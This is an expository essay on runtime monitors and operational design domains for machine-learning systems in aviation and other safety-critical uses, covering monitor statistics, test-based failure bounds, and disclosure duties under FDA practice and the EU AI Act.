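A system needs a runtime monitor to refuse a blurred photograph or keep a taxi off a flooded road. The monitor detects when conditions during use are outside the domain. To build one, engineers have to turn a written description of the domain into a calculation on each input. Aviation is a good example because aircraft manufacturers already specify the conditions in which each part of an aircraft has to work.

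### A flight envelope described through data

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues start with the conditions in which the whole aircraft must operate. They pass some of these down to each subsystem, then to the component that contains the network, and finally to the network. Each level has its own operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is designed to work. The parameters of an ODD cover the environment (such as air temperature), the aircraft's operation (such as altitude) and the system's health (such as whether a sensor may have failed). Where it matters, the description also includes how often the values occur, which definition 3.1 of the ISO/IEC standard leaves out.

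Their example is a flight envelope, the allowed combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound). For a network used during take-off, the limits are:

| ODD | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 feet |
| Component, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 feet |
| Network | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 feet |

The network has a narrower range than its component because there are too few data on take-offs below sea level. The component must still handle those take-offs, for example by switching to another function. The "as operated" row covers heavy cargo aircraft, which can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If no requirement covers these aircraft, the developers discover the gap only in service.

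Kaakai and colleagues sort the data that a network may receive into categories:

- *Nominal* data are correct and lie in the interior of the ODD.
- An *edge case* has one parameter at its limit, such as Mach 0.1 at sea level.
- A *corner case* has several parameters at their limits, such as Mach 0.4 at sea level. Some corners are infeasible. No aircraft stands still on a runway at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high.
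- An *outlier* lies outside the ODD. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the network but a corner case for the component around it.
- An *inlier* is in the ODD only because of an error, for example when a scaling mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000.
- *Novelty* data lie within the ODD as written, but a more complete description would have excluded them.

A range check catches outliers but not inliers or novelty data. A second, independent altitude reading might expose the inlier. Novelty data are harder to catch. In the example, the developers left out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day, and the network responds as if to a different take-off. The example uses Mach 0.3 and 0.225, which greatly exaggerates the effect. At 14,000 feet, 20 degrees of warming would lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.29.

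This is the same fault as leaving lighting out of the specification for a face detector. Kaakai and colleagues warn that runtime monitoring may not detect novelty data, because developers who could detect such data would have included the missing parameter. Their warning seems slightly too pessimistic, since an aircraft may well carry a thermometer that the developers overlooked, but a monitor can still check only the parameters that somebody thought of.

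When the input is an image, developers also have to translate conditions in the world into properties of the picture. Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues did this in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) for a camera system that detects intruding drones. Their system-level ODD covers drones between 0.5 and 1 metre in size. Their image-level ODD limits the size of objects in the image and its average brightness, and requires drones to appear equally often in all parts of the image. In the original data, 70% of the objects were in a narrow central area, so they surrounded each picture with background images and cropped a window at a random position around the drone.

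The requirement about position is useful when collecting data, but a monitor cannot check it on a single image, because a drone in the centre violates it only if the same thing happens in many images, such as a thousand in a row. The specification gives object size as an area of up to 400 square pixels, but the dataset check counts boxes smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 square pixels. A range check based on the 400 figure would reject objects that are ordinary in the dataset.

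### A helicopter weight estimator and its validity signal

Helicopters have no sensor for their weight, so crews estimate it cautiously by adding up the empty weight, crew, fuel and load. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight during take-off. Its input is 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second for about 12 seconds. The 25 samples of each parameter make 350 numbers in total.

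Each sensor has a physical range, for example 0 to 90 metres per second for speed. The ODD may be narrower than these ranges because the data cover some conditions too thinly or the network performs badly in some of them. The component that contains the network must output "validity=True" when the inputs are in the ODD and "validity=False" when they are not. To check this, it applies fixed rules, such as requiring one parameter to be below a set limit and another to be above one.

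Excluding conditions where the network performs badly is sensible engineering, but it brings back the risk of circularity, so the developers need fresh data to test the new limits.

The network's last step forces its estimate to lie between the empty weight and the maximum take-off weight, so a wrong estimate never looks absurd. This makes the validity signal more important. If a crew overloaded the helicopter, the estimate would still be at or below the permitted maximum. All 14 parameters could also be within their ranges, and the signal would then be "True".

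On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, within the required 3%. For a helicopter with a five-tonne maximum, that is 95 kilograms. Valot and colleagues resampled the test data 10,000 times and concluded with 99% confidence that the average error is below 2%. They intend this bound to cover the whole ODD, including future flights. But resampling past flights can't measure how the network performs in parts of the ODD where few helicopters have flown. They also don't report how often the signal would turn "False" in service, which an operator would need to know.

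### ODD, training distribution and model scope

An input can comply with the ODD and resemble the training data, yet still produce a wrong output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish the ODD and the training distribution from the *model scope*, the set of inputs that a particular network $f$ handles correctly:

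$$S_f = \{x : f(x)\text{ is correct}\}.$$

Nobody can write down this set in advance, because doing so requires knowing the right answer for every input. It also differs between networks, even if they share the same training data and ODD.

Dario and colleagues study a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Their ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position and attitude within a "landing cone". For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and may roll by at most 10 degrees. These invented cases show how the three sets can overlap:

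| In the ODD? | In the training distribution? | Correct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network finds the runway on an ordinary approach. |
| Yes | Yes | No | On an equally ordinary approach, it marks only half the runway. |
| Yes | No | Yes | It finds a runway in a desert, although the training data had no deserts. |
| Yes | No | No | In another desert, it mistakes a road for the runway. |
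| No | No | Yes | The aircraft rolls by 12 degrees, and the network still finds the runway. |

The second row is the hardest case for a monitor to detect, because neither the conditions nor the picture is unusual. Some of these errors come from deliberately altered images that look normal to people, but often the cause is unknown.

Training data can also lie outside the ODD. Only 7,868 (64%) of the dataset's 12,212 training images were within the landing cone, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest. In their diagram, the model scope is entirely inside the ODD, because inputs outside the ODD should never reach the network. That is reasonable when designing a system, but the last row would be an exception to the claim in clause 5.2.

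### How the main monitors work

A range check, such as the helicopter's validity signal, compares measured values with fixed limits. It is easy to understand and test, but it needs a measurement of each quantity it checks, and a camera image does not come with one for fog density.

Other monitors use the network itself. The simplest looks at output confidence. A classifier produces a score $z_i$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

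$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Normally $T=1$, and the monitor raises an alarm if the largest $p_i$ is too low. The weakness of this method is that the network can be overconfident. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network on handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence.

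Raising the softmax temperature $T$ spreads out confidence values that are bunched near 1. With three classes and scores of 6, 2 and 1, the top confidence is 97.6% at $T=1$ and 68.8% at $T=3$. At $T=3$, Cheng and colleagues could filter out many of the clothing pictures with a 60% confidence cutoff while still accepting most digits.

A monitor can also measure distance in feature space. The features are the numbers that a layer inside the network computes for an input. If $\mu$ is their average over the training data and $\Sigma$ records how they vary together, the Mahalanobis distance of a new input with features $z$ is

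$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input 2 above average on both has a distance of 2.1, while an input 2 above on one and 2 below on the other has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself. The cutoff often depends on assuming that features follow a normal distribution, in which only 0.3% of values are more than three standard deviations from the mean. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality instead, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance but guarantees only that at most 11% of values are that far from the mean.

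A simpler method monitors activation patterns. The monitor records each element in a layer as 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not, and stores every pattern that occurs in training. In use, it raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a chosen number of places. A related method, the box monitor, stores the lowest and highest training value of each element and raises an alarm if a new value falls outside that range. A single box can include large empty regions between groups of training examples, so some versions use a separate box for each group.

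Box monitors can also help apply formal proofs to a network in use. A verifier can prove that no combination of values inside the box leads to a forbidden output, which is much easier than proving it for every possible image. During use, the monitor checks whether the values each input produces stay in the box. If they do, the proof applies to that input. The output may still be wrong for the scene in front of the camera, because the proof covers only the layers after the box.

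### AUROC, false alarms and rare inputs

Researchers usually compare monitors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC for the pneumonia networks. Here it measures how well the alarm scores separate inputs outside the domain from those inside it. The AUROC summarises performance across all possible alarm thresholds, but a deployed monitor has to use a single threshold.

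The false-positive rate at 95% detection is more concrete. The tester sets the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of the inputs from outside the domain, then reports the share of inputs from inside it that also cause an alarm. Many papers instead report the share of outside inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of inside inputs pass. A figure of 20% may therefore mean that the monitor raises false alarms on a fifth of the inside inputs or that it misses a fifth of the outside ones.

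Neither measure depends on how common outside inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs lie outside the domain. A monitor that catches 95% of these 100 inputs raises 95 correct alarms. If it also raises an alarm for 5% of the other 9,900 inputs, it adds 495 false alarms, so only 16% of its 590 alarms are correct. If 10% of the inputs were outside, 68% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of inputs are outside, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

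Developers might accept missing more inputs outside the domain to reduce false alarms, but these misses can be dangerous. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyzes a system that warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches a no-entry sign. A network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. Pai requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the system then fails to confirm a sign about once in 20,000 times, which is within the limit of once in 5,000. But if fog raised the miss rate to 30% and no monitor detected the change, the system would fail about once in 26 times. The failure rate could be even higher in practice, because fog affects all 12 images and the misses would therefore not be independent.

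There is also a limit on what any monitor can achieve. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs inside the domain and $Q$ the distribution of those outside. Then for every monitor,

$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs. If it is 0.7, a monitor with 5% false alarms misses at least 25% of the outside inputs. When the developers have omitted an attribute such as air temperature, $P$ and $Q$ may be identical in everything that the monitor can measure. The distance is then zero, and the monitor does no better than random alarms.

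The training data contain examples only of $P$, so developers have to guess what $Q$ will be like, even if the two are far apart. A monitor tuned on one guess may fail if $Q$ turns out to be different. Cheng and colleagues cite their own test as an example of poor data collection because clothing was the only unfamiliar input they used.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on their runway detector. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the landing cone. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor was a box monitor on the network's last layer before the output, built only from correct detections.

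The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in training. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together. By this strict measure, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (Each image contains one runway, so the reported recall of 78.1% implies at least 21.9%. The two figures presumably come from slightly different calculations.) The table gives shares of all images:

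| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors reject about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that they complement one another. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 41% of the errors. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three accept, compared with 20.2% without monitoring. Only the model-scope monitor clearly singled out errors, since the network was wrong on 38% of the images it rejected.

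The ODD monitor's results, which are relevant to clause 5.2, show that the network was wrong on about 22% of the images outside the landing cone and about 20% of those inside it, so leaving the specified domain made little difference in this test. The difference may have been larger further from the cone or in conditions that the monitor did not check.

Fog is one such condition. Dario and colleagues applied five of the corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich at three levels of severity. Their ODD excludes fog, but the dataset has no information about weather, so the ODD monitor checked only position and attitude. A foggy image could therefore violate the ODD and still pass. The table shows what the other two monitors did in some of these tests, again as shares of all images:

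| Corruption | Network errors | Rejected by OOD monitor | Errors it accepted | Rejected by model-scope monitor | Errors it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 12.6% | 19.2% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 17.0% | 32.6% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 0% | 21.0% | 32.7% |
| Heavy random noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 13.2% | 76.9% |

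The OOD monitor rejected every image under defocus blur and heavy noise, so it let no errors through. That is probably the right response to heavy noise, where the network was wrong on four images out of five. In heavy fog, however, the network was right on 71% of the images, and the monitor still rejected nearly all of them. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions are rare, but how rare they are depends on where the aircraft flies.

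With heavy noise, the model-scope monitor rejected 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones, probably because it examines the features of the runways that the network detects. If the network misses the runway, the monitor may have nothing unusual to examine.

These results support the common criticism that OOD detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the network's output is wrong. Dario and colleagues cite Guérin and colleagues, who found that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. Networks handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. Testers should therefore also score a detector by the errors it catches and the correct outputs it rejects. For example, the AUROC for telling digits from clothing does not measure how well the detector catches digits that the network misreads.

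Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images to be suitable for safety-critical systems. They tested simple monitors rather than the best available, using synthetic images and a small network. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to evaluate monitors than about how well the best ones perform.

### Aviation guidance in 2026

In concept papers, the second of which dates from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of neural networks to specify the ODD, show that the data represent it and provide measurable bounds on performance with new inputs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment. It also excludes components at assurance levels A and B, the most demanding.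 The helicopter weight estimator, for which Valot and colleagues assume level C, would fall within these limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

The US Federal Aviation Administration instead works project by project. One of the first projects was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. It is rated level D, which is low criticality, because the pilot makes the decision. The agency and the company agreed on what evidence would be sufficient and recorded the agreement in an official paper.

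The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are developing a common industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which is still a draft. The draft was open for comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies from that August, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. By October 2026 the target had moved to 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the working group responsible. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

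The weight estimator's design includes a separate OOD detector that would learn from unlabelled data. Valot and colleagues note that the ED-324 standard does not currently cover this kind of learning, so a manufacturer would have to find another way to show that the detector works. The design also includes a validity signal, which consists of fixed rules that engineers can check with established methods.

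## What may be claimed about a deployed system

A hospital or an office manager who buys a system with a neural network usually can't repeat the developer's tests and has to rely on the developer's description of the results. The buyer cannot tell from "99% accurate" what counted as an error, which inputs the testers used, or whether the figure applies to the building where the system will run.

### A bare claim and a complete one

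A complete claim contains seven items. The table lists them and gives a complete version of the claim "99% accurate" for a face-capture system. The system, its tests and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Task and measure | The software finds the face of a visitor at an office entrance. The measures are the share of faces it finds and the share of empty frames in which it wrongly reports a face. |
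| Attributes and their bounds | Adults; faces 40 to 400 pixels wide and more than 70% visible; head turned by at most 15 degrees; camera at most 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below face level; 100 to 1,000 lux at the face. |
| Source and date of the test data | One frame each of 3,000 different visitors within these bounds, and 3,000 empty frames, drawn at random from four entrances in March and April 2026. None of the entrances supplied training data. |
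| Software and hardware version | Network version 4.2 with 8-bit arithmetic, on processor A, with camera B and a 6-millimetre lens. |
| Result and uncertainty | It found 2,970 of 3,000 faces, or 99.0% (95% interval: 98.6% to 99.3%). It reported a face in 12 of 3,000 empty frames, or 0.4% (0.2% to 0.7%). |
| Behaviour outside the domain | It found 305 of 500 faces that were 25 to 39 pixels wide, or 61% (57% to 65%). Nobody has tested it on children. |
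| Who checks the field inputs | The installer measures the camera's position and the light. The software raises an alarm if the picture gets too dark. The building manager looks through 200 random frames a month. |

The first row defines the 99% as the share of faces found. A salesperson could instead have advertised that the software handled 99.6% of empty frames correctly, or 99.3% of all 6,000 frames, and both figures would also be true of these tests.

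The bounds are based on the standard's face-capture example, with specific limits in place of its loose phrases and added limits on lighting, age and head angle. An installer can now use a tape measure and a light meter to check whether an entrance qualifies.

The version matters because developers often adapt a finished network to particular hardware, which can change its numerical accuracy. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC recommends statistical tests after such an adaptation to check that the network still meets its thresholds. For a language model, the version has to include the harness, because GPT-6 Astra's score on the same games depended heavily on which harness it used.

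The last row is hard to fulfil because the software can measure a face only after finding it. It can measure the brightness of every frame, but a face too small for it to find leaves no record. Somebody therefore has to look at random frames. If 2% of the frames lay outside the domain, the chance that 200 random frames would include none of them is $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%, so the manager would almost certainly find the problem within a month.

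The draft of Part 3 overlaps with this list, although no standard prescribes this exact list. The draft requires an organisation to document the intended domain with its attributes. The organisation must also state whether it assessed robustness inside or outside that domain and, if outside, under which conditions. The draft also recognises robustness from an organisational measure, such as handing control to an operator. Assessors can then test whether the system detects the conditions that should trigger the handover.

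### What 3,000 tests without a failure allow

Suppose the testers run 3,000 independent tests inside the domain and find no failures. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, and the 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{3000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

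If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would have no failures. Since $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate when none of them fail.

This limit covers only inputs inside the domain. Let $q$ be the share of field inputs outside it, and suppose nobody knows how the system handles them. The system might then fail on all of them, and the limit for the whole service is

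$$(1-q)\,p + q = 0.98 \times 0.1\% + 2\% \approx 2.1\%$$

if $q$ is 2%. Two inputs in a hundred have raised the limit about twentyfold.

More tests inside the domain would hardly lower the limit for the service. With 30,000 clean tests instead of 3,000, $p$ falls to 0.01%, but the limit is still 2.01%. Even with only 3,000 tests, halving the share of inputs outside the domain lowers the limit to 1.1%. Evidence that the system fails on at most half of the outside inputs would have the same effect, which is a good reason to test some of them and publish the result.

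A monitor can also lower the limit, but the system then answers fewer inputs. If the monitor refuses 95% of the outside inputs and, by mistake, 5% of the inside ones, only 0.1% of all inputs are both outside and accepted, and wrong outputs make up at most 0.2% of all inputs. But the system refuses 6.8% of all inputs, so a claim that mentioned only the 0.2% would be incomplete.

The 2.1% is an upper limit, not a forecast. Networks often do well on inputs outside their specified domain, as the runway detector did just outside its landing cone. The service's true failure rate could therefore be far below 2.1%, but the tests don't show whether it is.

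The calculation also depends on how the testers chose their inputs:

- The tests have to be independent. If the 3,000 frames showed only 100 people, and the system either found a person in all 30 of their frames or in none, there would in effect be 100 tests. The limit inside the domain would then be 3%.
- The mix of inputs has to match the field. If 300 of the 3,000 faces were half-profile, the clean result limits the failure rate for half-profile faces alone only to about 1%.
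- Somebody has to measure $q$. If 20 of 1,000 random field inputs lay outside the domain, the true share could still be as high as 2.9% at 95% confidence. This raises the limit for the service to about 3.0%. Because both limits might be wrong, the confidence in the combined figure is only at least 90%.

A new version of the network also starts again from zero tests, unless the developer can show that the change doesn't affect the result.

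### What the buyers of medical devices can read

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises each medical device for stated indications for use, which name the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. These indications resemble a domain, but they describe patients rather than inputs. An indication such as "adults with suspected pneumonia" covers every hospital and scanner, including the hospitals where the networks of Zech and colleagues did worse.

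The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the software and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A hospital that reads a performance figure should therefore find out which version of the software it describes and whether such a plan exists.

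Public summaries of medical devices that use machine learning often omit details about performance and patients. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 such devices that the agency authorised in 2024, then a record for one year. Of these, 28 (16.7%) reported a change control plan. Fewer than a fifth disclosed complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of sick and of healthy patients that a device classifies correctly. A clinic needs both figures to calculate how many of the device's alarms will be correct at its own rate of disease. Only 15.5% of the summaries gave the patients' race or ethnicity.

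According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), 95.5% of the devices in its sample lacked information on the demographic characteristics of the study population, and 91.3% lacked an assessment of bias. The few assessments mostly concerned sex and age. Reporting of bias improved after 2020, but 80.7% of devices still lacked relevant demographic information about the people in the training or test data.

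Even an attribute as simple as a patient's age may be missing. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) examined which devices the FDA had authorised for children. It found that summaries and indications for use reported age ranges and clinical evidence unevenly, and that the type of model, the source of its training data and how often the manufacturer updated it could not be consistently determined.

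These surveys count only publicly available information. Manufacturers may have given the agency more, so a gap in a summary doesn't show that nobody did the test, but the buyer still lacks the information. The surveys also don't isolate neural networks, because the FDA's list, as *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes it, is a heterogeneous group that includes implants, imaging systems and software sold on its own.

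Longer summaries might not solve the problem. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest, as a hypothesis to be tested, that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give outsiders little useful information. This is plausible because a summary could describe a network's architecture at length without mentioning which scanners produced the test images.

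### Intended purpose and instructions for use in the EU

The European Union's AI Act ties its rules for individual systems to their *intended purpose*. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system professionally.

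Instructions for use, technical documentation, promotional materials and sales statements all help to establish the intended purpose. Suppose the manual for the invented face-capture system restricts it to indoor entrances, but the provider claims in a brochure that it works anywhere. Both count, and the definition doesn't specify which prevails. A provider who wants the limits in the manual to hold has to keep them in the advertising too.

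Article 3 defines performance as the "ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". Clause 5.2 of the ISO/IEC standard similarly measures a network against its goal. A public benchmark score is therefore evidence of performance in the Act's sense only as far as the benchmark resembles the intended use.

The most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 13 (RGPD, *Article 13*) requires providers to supply instructions for use with "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. The instructions must include, among other things, the system's level of accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. According to an explanatory passage of the Act (Mishcon, *Recital 72*), the aim is to help deployers understand the system's strengths and limitations.

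Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act sets no general minimum, such as 95% accuracy. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*).

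These articles cover much of the seven-item claim, but they don't expressly require a confidence interval or the date of the test data. A provider could probably declare "99.0% of faces found" without mentioning that the figure comes from 100 people. A careful deployer should ask for the missing items in the contract.

For now, a deployer may have only the contract to rely on. The Act was to apply these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in its Annex III, including remote biometric identification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that are products under the safety laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products, have until 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

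If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Two buyers of similar cameras in 2029 could therefore get very different instructions, because one design is from 2027 and the other from 2028. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

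Whether a system is high-risk also depends on its use. A face detector that only counts visitors doesn't compare anyone with a database, so it doesn't perform biometric identification under Article 3 and may well fall outside the high-risk rules. If a company builds the same network into a system that identifies people at a distance, the whole system is likely to be high-risk, even if the network receives the same inputs.

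Declared accuracy describes the system before its release, because Article 3 defines testing data as data for confirming the expected performance before the system goes on the market or into service. After that, the Act relies on post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and review experience from use to correct problems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template. This guidance would be a natural place to ask providers what share of field inputs lies outside the tested domain.

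### The legal standing of ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For example, a hospital could require a supplier to specify the domain as the clause describes.

Under European law, providers who follow a harmonised standard published in the EU's *Official Journal* are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The international subcommittee prepared ISO/IEC 24029-2 together with the European committee on AI, CEN/CLC/JTC 21, but this cooperation doesn't make it a European standard or give it this legal effect.

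ISO/IEC 24029-2 has apparently not become a European standard. A proposed identical European edition was still listed in catalogues as "in development" in December 2024, with the close of a review in January 2023 as the last recorded step, though the project may have progressed since. National bodies have adopted the international text directly. The British edition is BS ISO/IEC 24029-2, and there are identical Danish and Norwegian editions. None of these titles includes "EN", which marks a European standard.

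The European bodies did adopt Part 1 of the series, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, in December 2023. As a technical report, it gives background on existing methods and sets no requirements. A provider who follows Part 2 may produce useful evidence about robustness but, on this record, gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Models without a single purpose

The first row of the table is for the task, which the provider of a general-purpose model can't supply. Article 3 defines such a model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and to become part of many different systems. A claim that the model is "90% accurate" would have to specify the tasks and their proportions, which differ for every customer.

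The Act deals with this by separating models from systems. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A company that turns a model into a high-risk system must specify the system's intended purpose, test it for that purpose and declare its accuracy.

This division suits products with restricted inputs. For example, the insurer can make a complete performance claim about its chatbot for German claims even if no one can make one about the underlying model. But the insurer may need details that only the model's provider has, such as known failures with long conversations. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of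 free and open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models are exempt.

General-purpose *systems*, such as a chat assistant sold directly to companies, are harder to fit into this scheme. They have a provider and a manual, but their purpose is so broad that the customer may in effect choose it by typing a request.

### Stated limits and foreseeable misuse

A provider who publishes a system's limits helps its users, because they can't stay within limits they haven't been told about. The provider often has no control over the system after the sale, so it would be unreasonable to hold the maker of an indoor camera responsible for every face the camera misses outdoors.

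But limits are also easy for the provider to write. If a stated limit always shifted responsibility to the user, providers could exclude every difficult condition, advertise the accuracy under the remaining ones, and still profit from sales to people who will predictably meet the excluded conditions. A limit such as "not for use in poor light" is especially convenient for the provider if the manual doesn't define poor light. Tesla's limits for Autopilot, which drivers had to enforce themselves, raised the same problem.

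The AI Act deals with unintended use mainly through the concept of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. Article 3 defines this as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of both intended use and such misuse. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances, under either kind of use, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

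Mounting the invented camera slightly too high because the ceiling has a convenient bracket is clearly foreseeable misuse. If the system were high-risk, the provider could not simply write "at most 30 degrees above face level" and ignore what happens at 40. Feeding it brain scans is probably not foreseeable. When a child walks through the office entrance, the deployer is using the system as intended, but the input still lies outside the domain. A warning against misuse does not address this case, so the provider has to test on children, detect them or arrange for a person to step in.

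The Act requires providers to evaluate risks under foreseeable misuse, but not to reach the advertised accuracy under that misuse. This requirement also applies only to high-risk systems, and a customer can make a system high-risk by using it for a purpose the provider didn't intend. CEELM's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's usage policy forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot. If an employee screens CVs with it anyway, their company may have changed the intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without noticing.

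In such a case, the European Union's amended Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one, which can include supplying documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in a usage policy can end the duty to tell the new provider about known failures, even though the new provider needs that information.

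One argument for the exemption is that without it, a small software company could owe documentation and technical access to any customer who ignored its terms. But informing a customer about known failures is much less of a burden than giving access for testing, and the legislators could have kept the duty to inform while waiving the rest. It is also unclear how the exemption fits with the written agreements that Article 25 requires from suppliers of high-risk systems. The Commission has to issue guidelines on the article, and these may settle the question.

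The Digital Omnibus gives a stated purpose much less weight in one area. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break this ban even if such images are not the system's intended purpose, provided that they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. Usage restrictions can be among the safeguards, but the provider must show that the measures as a whole prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

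No comparable rule covers ordinary losses of accuracy, and a ban would be far too severe for a camera that misses small faces. A milder rule would be sensible, under which a stated limit protects the provider only if the deployer can check it and the provider has taken reasonable steps against foreseeable breaches. "Faces at least 40 pixels wide", with a table of distances for each lens, would pass this test, but "suitable conditions only" would fail because the deployer could not check it.
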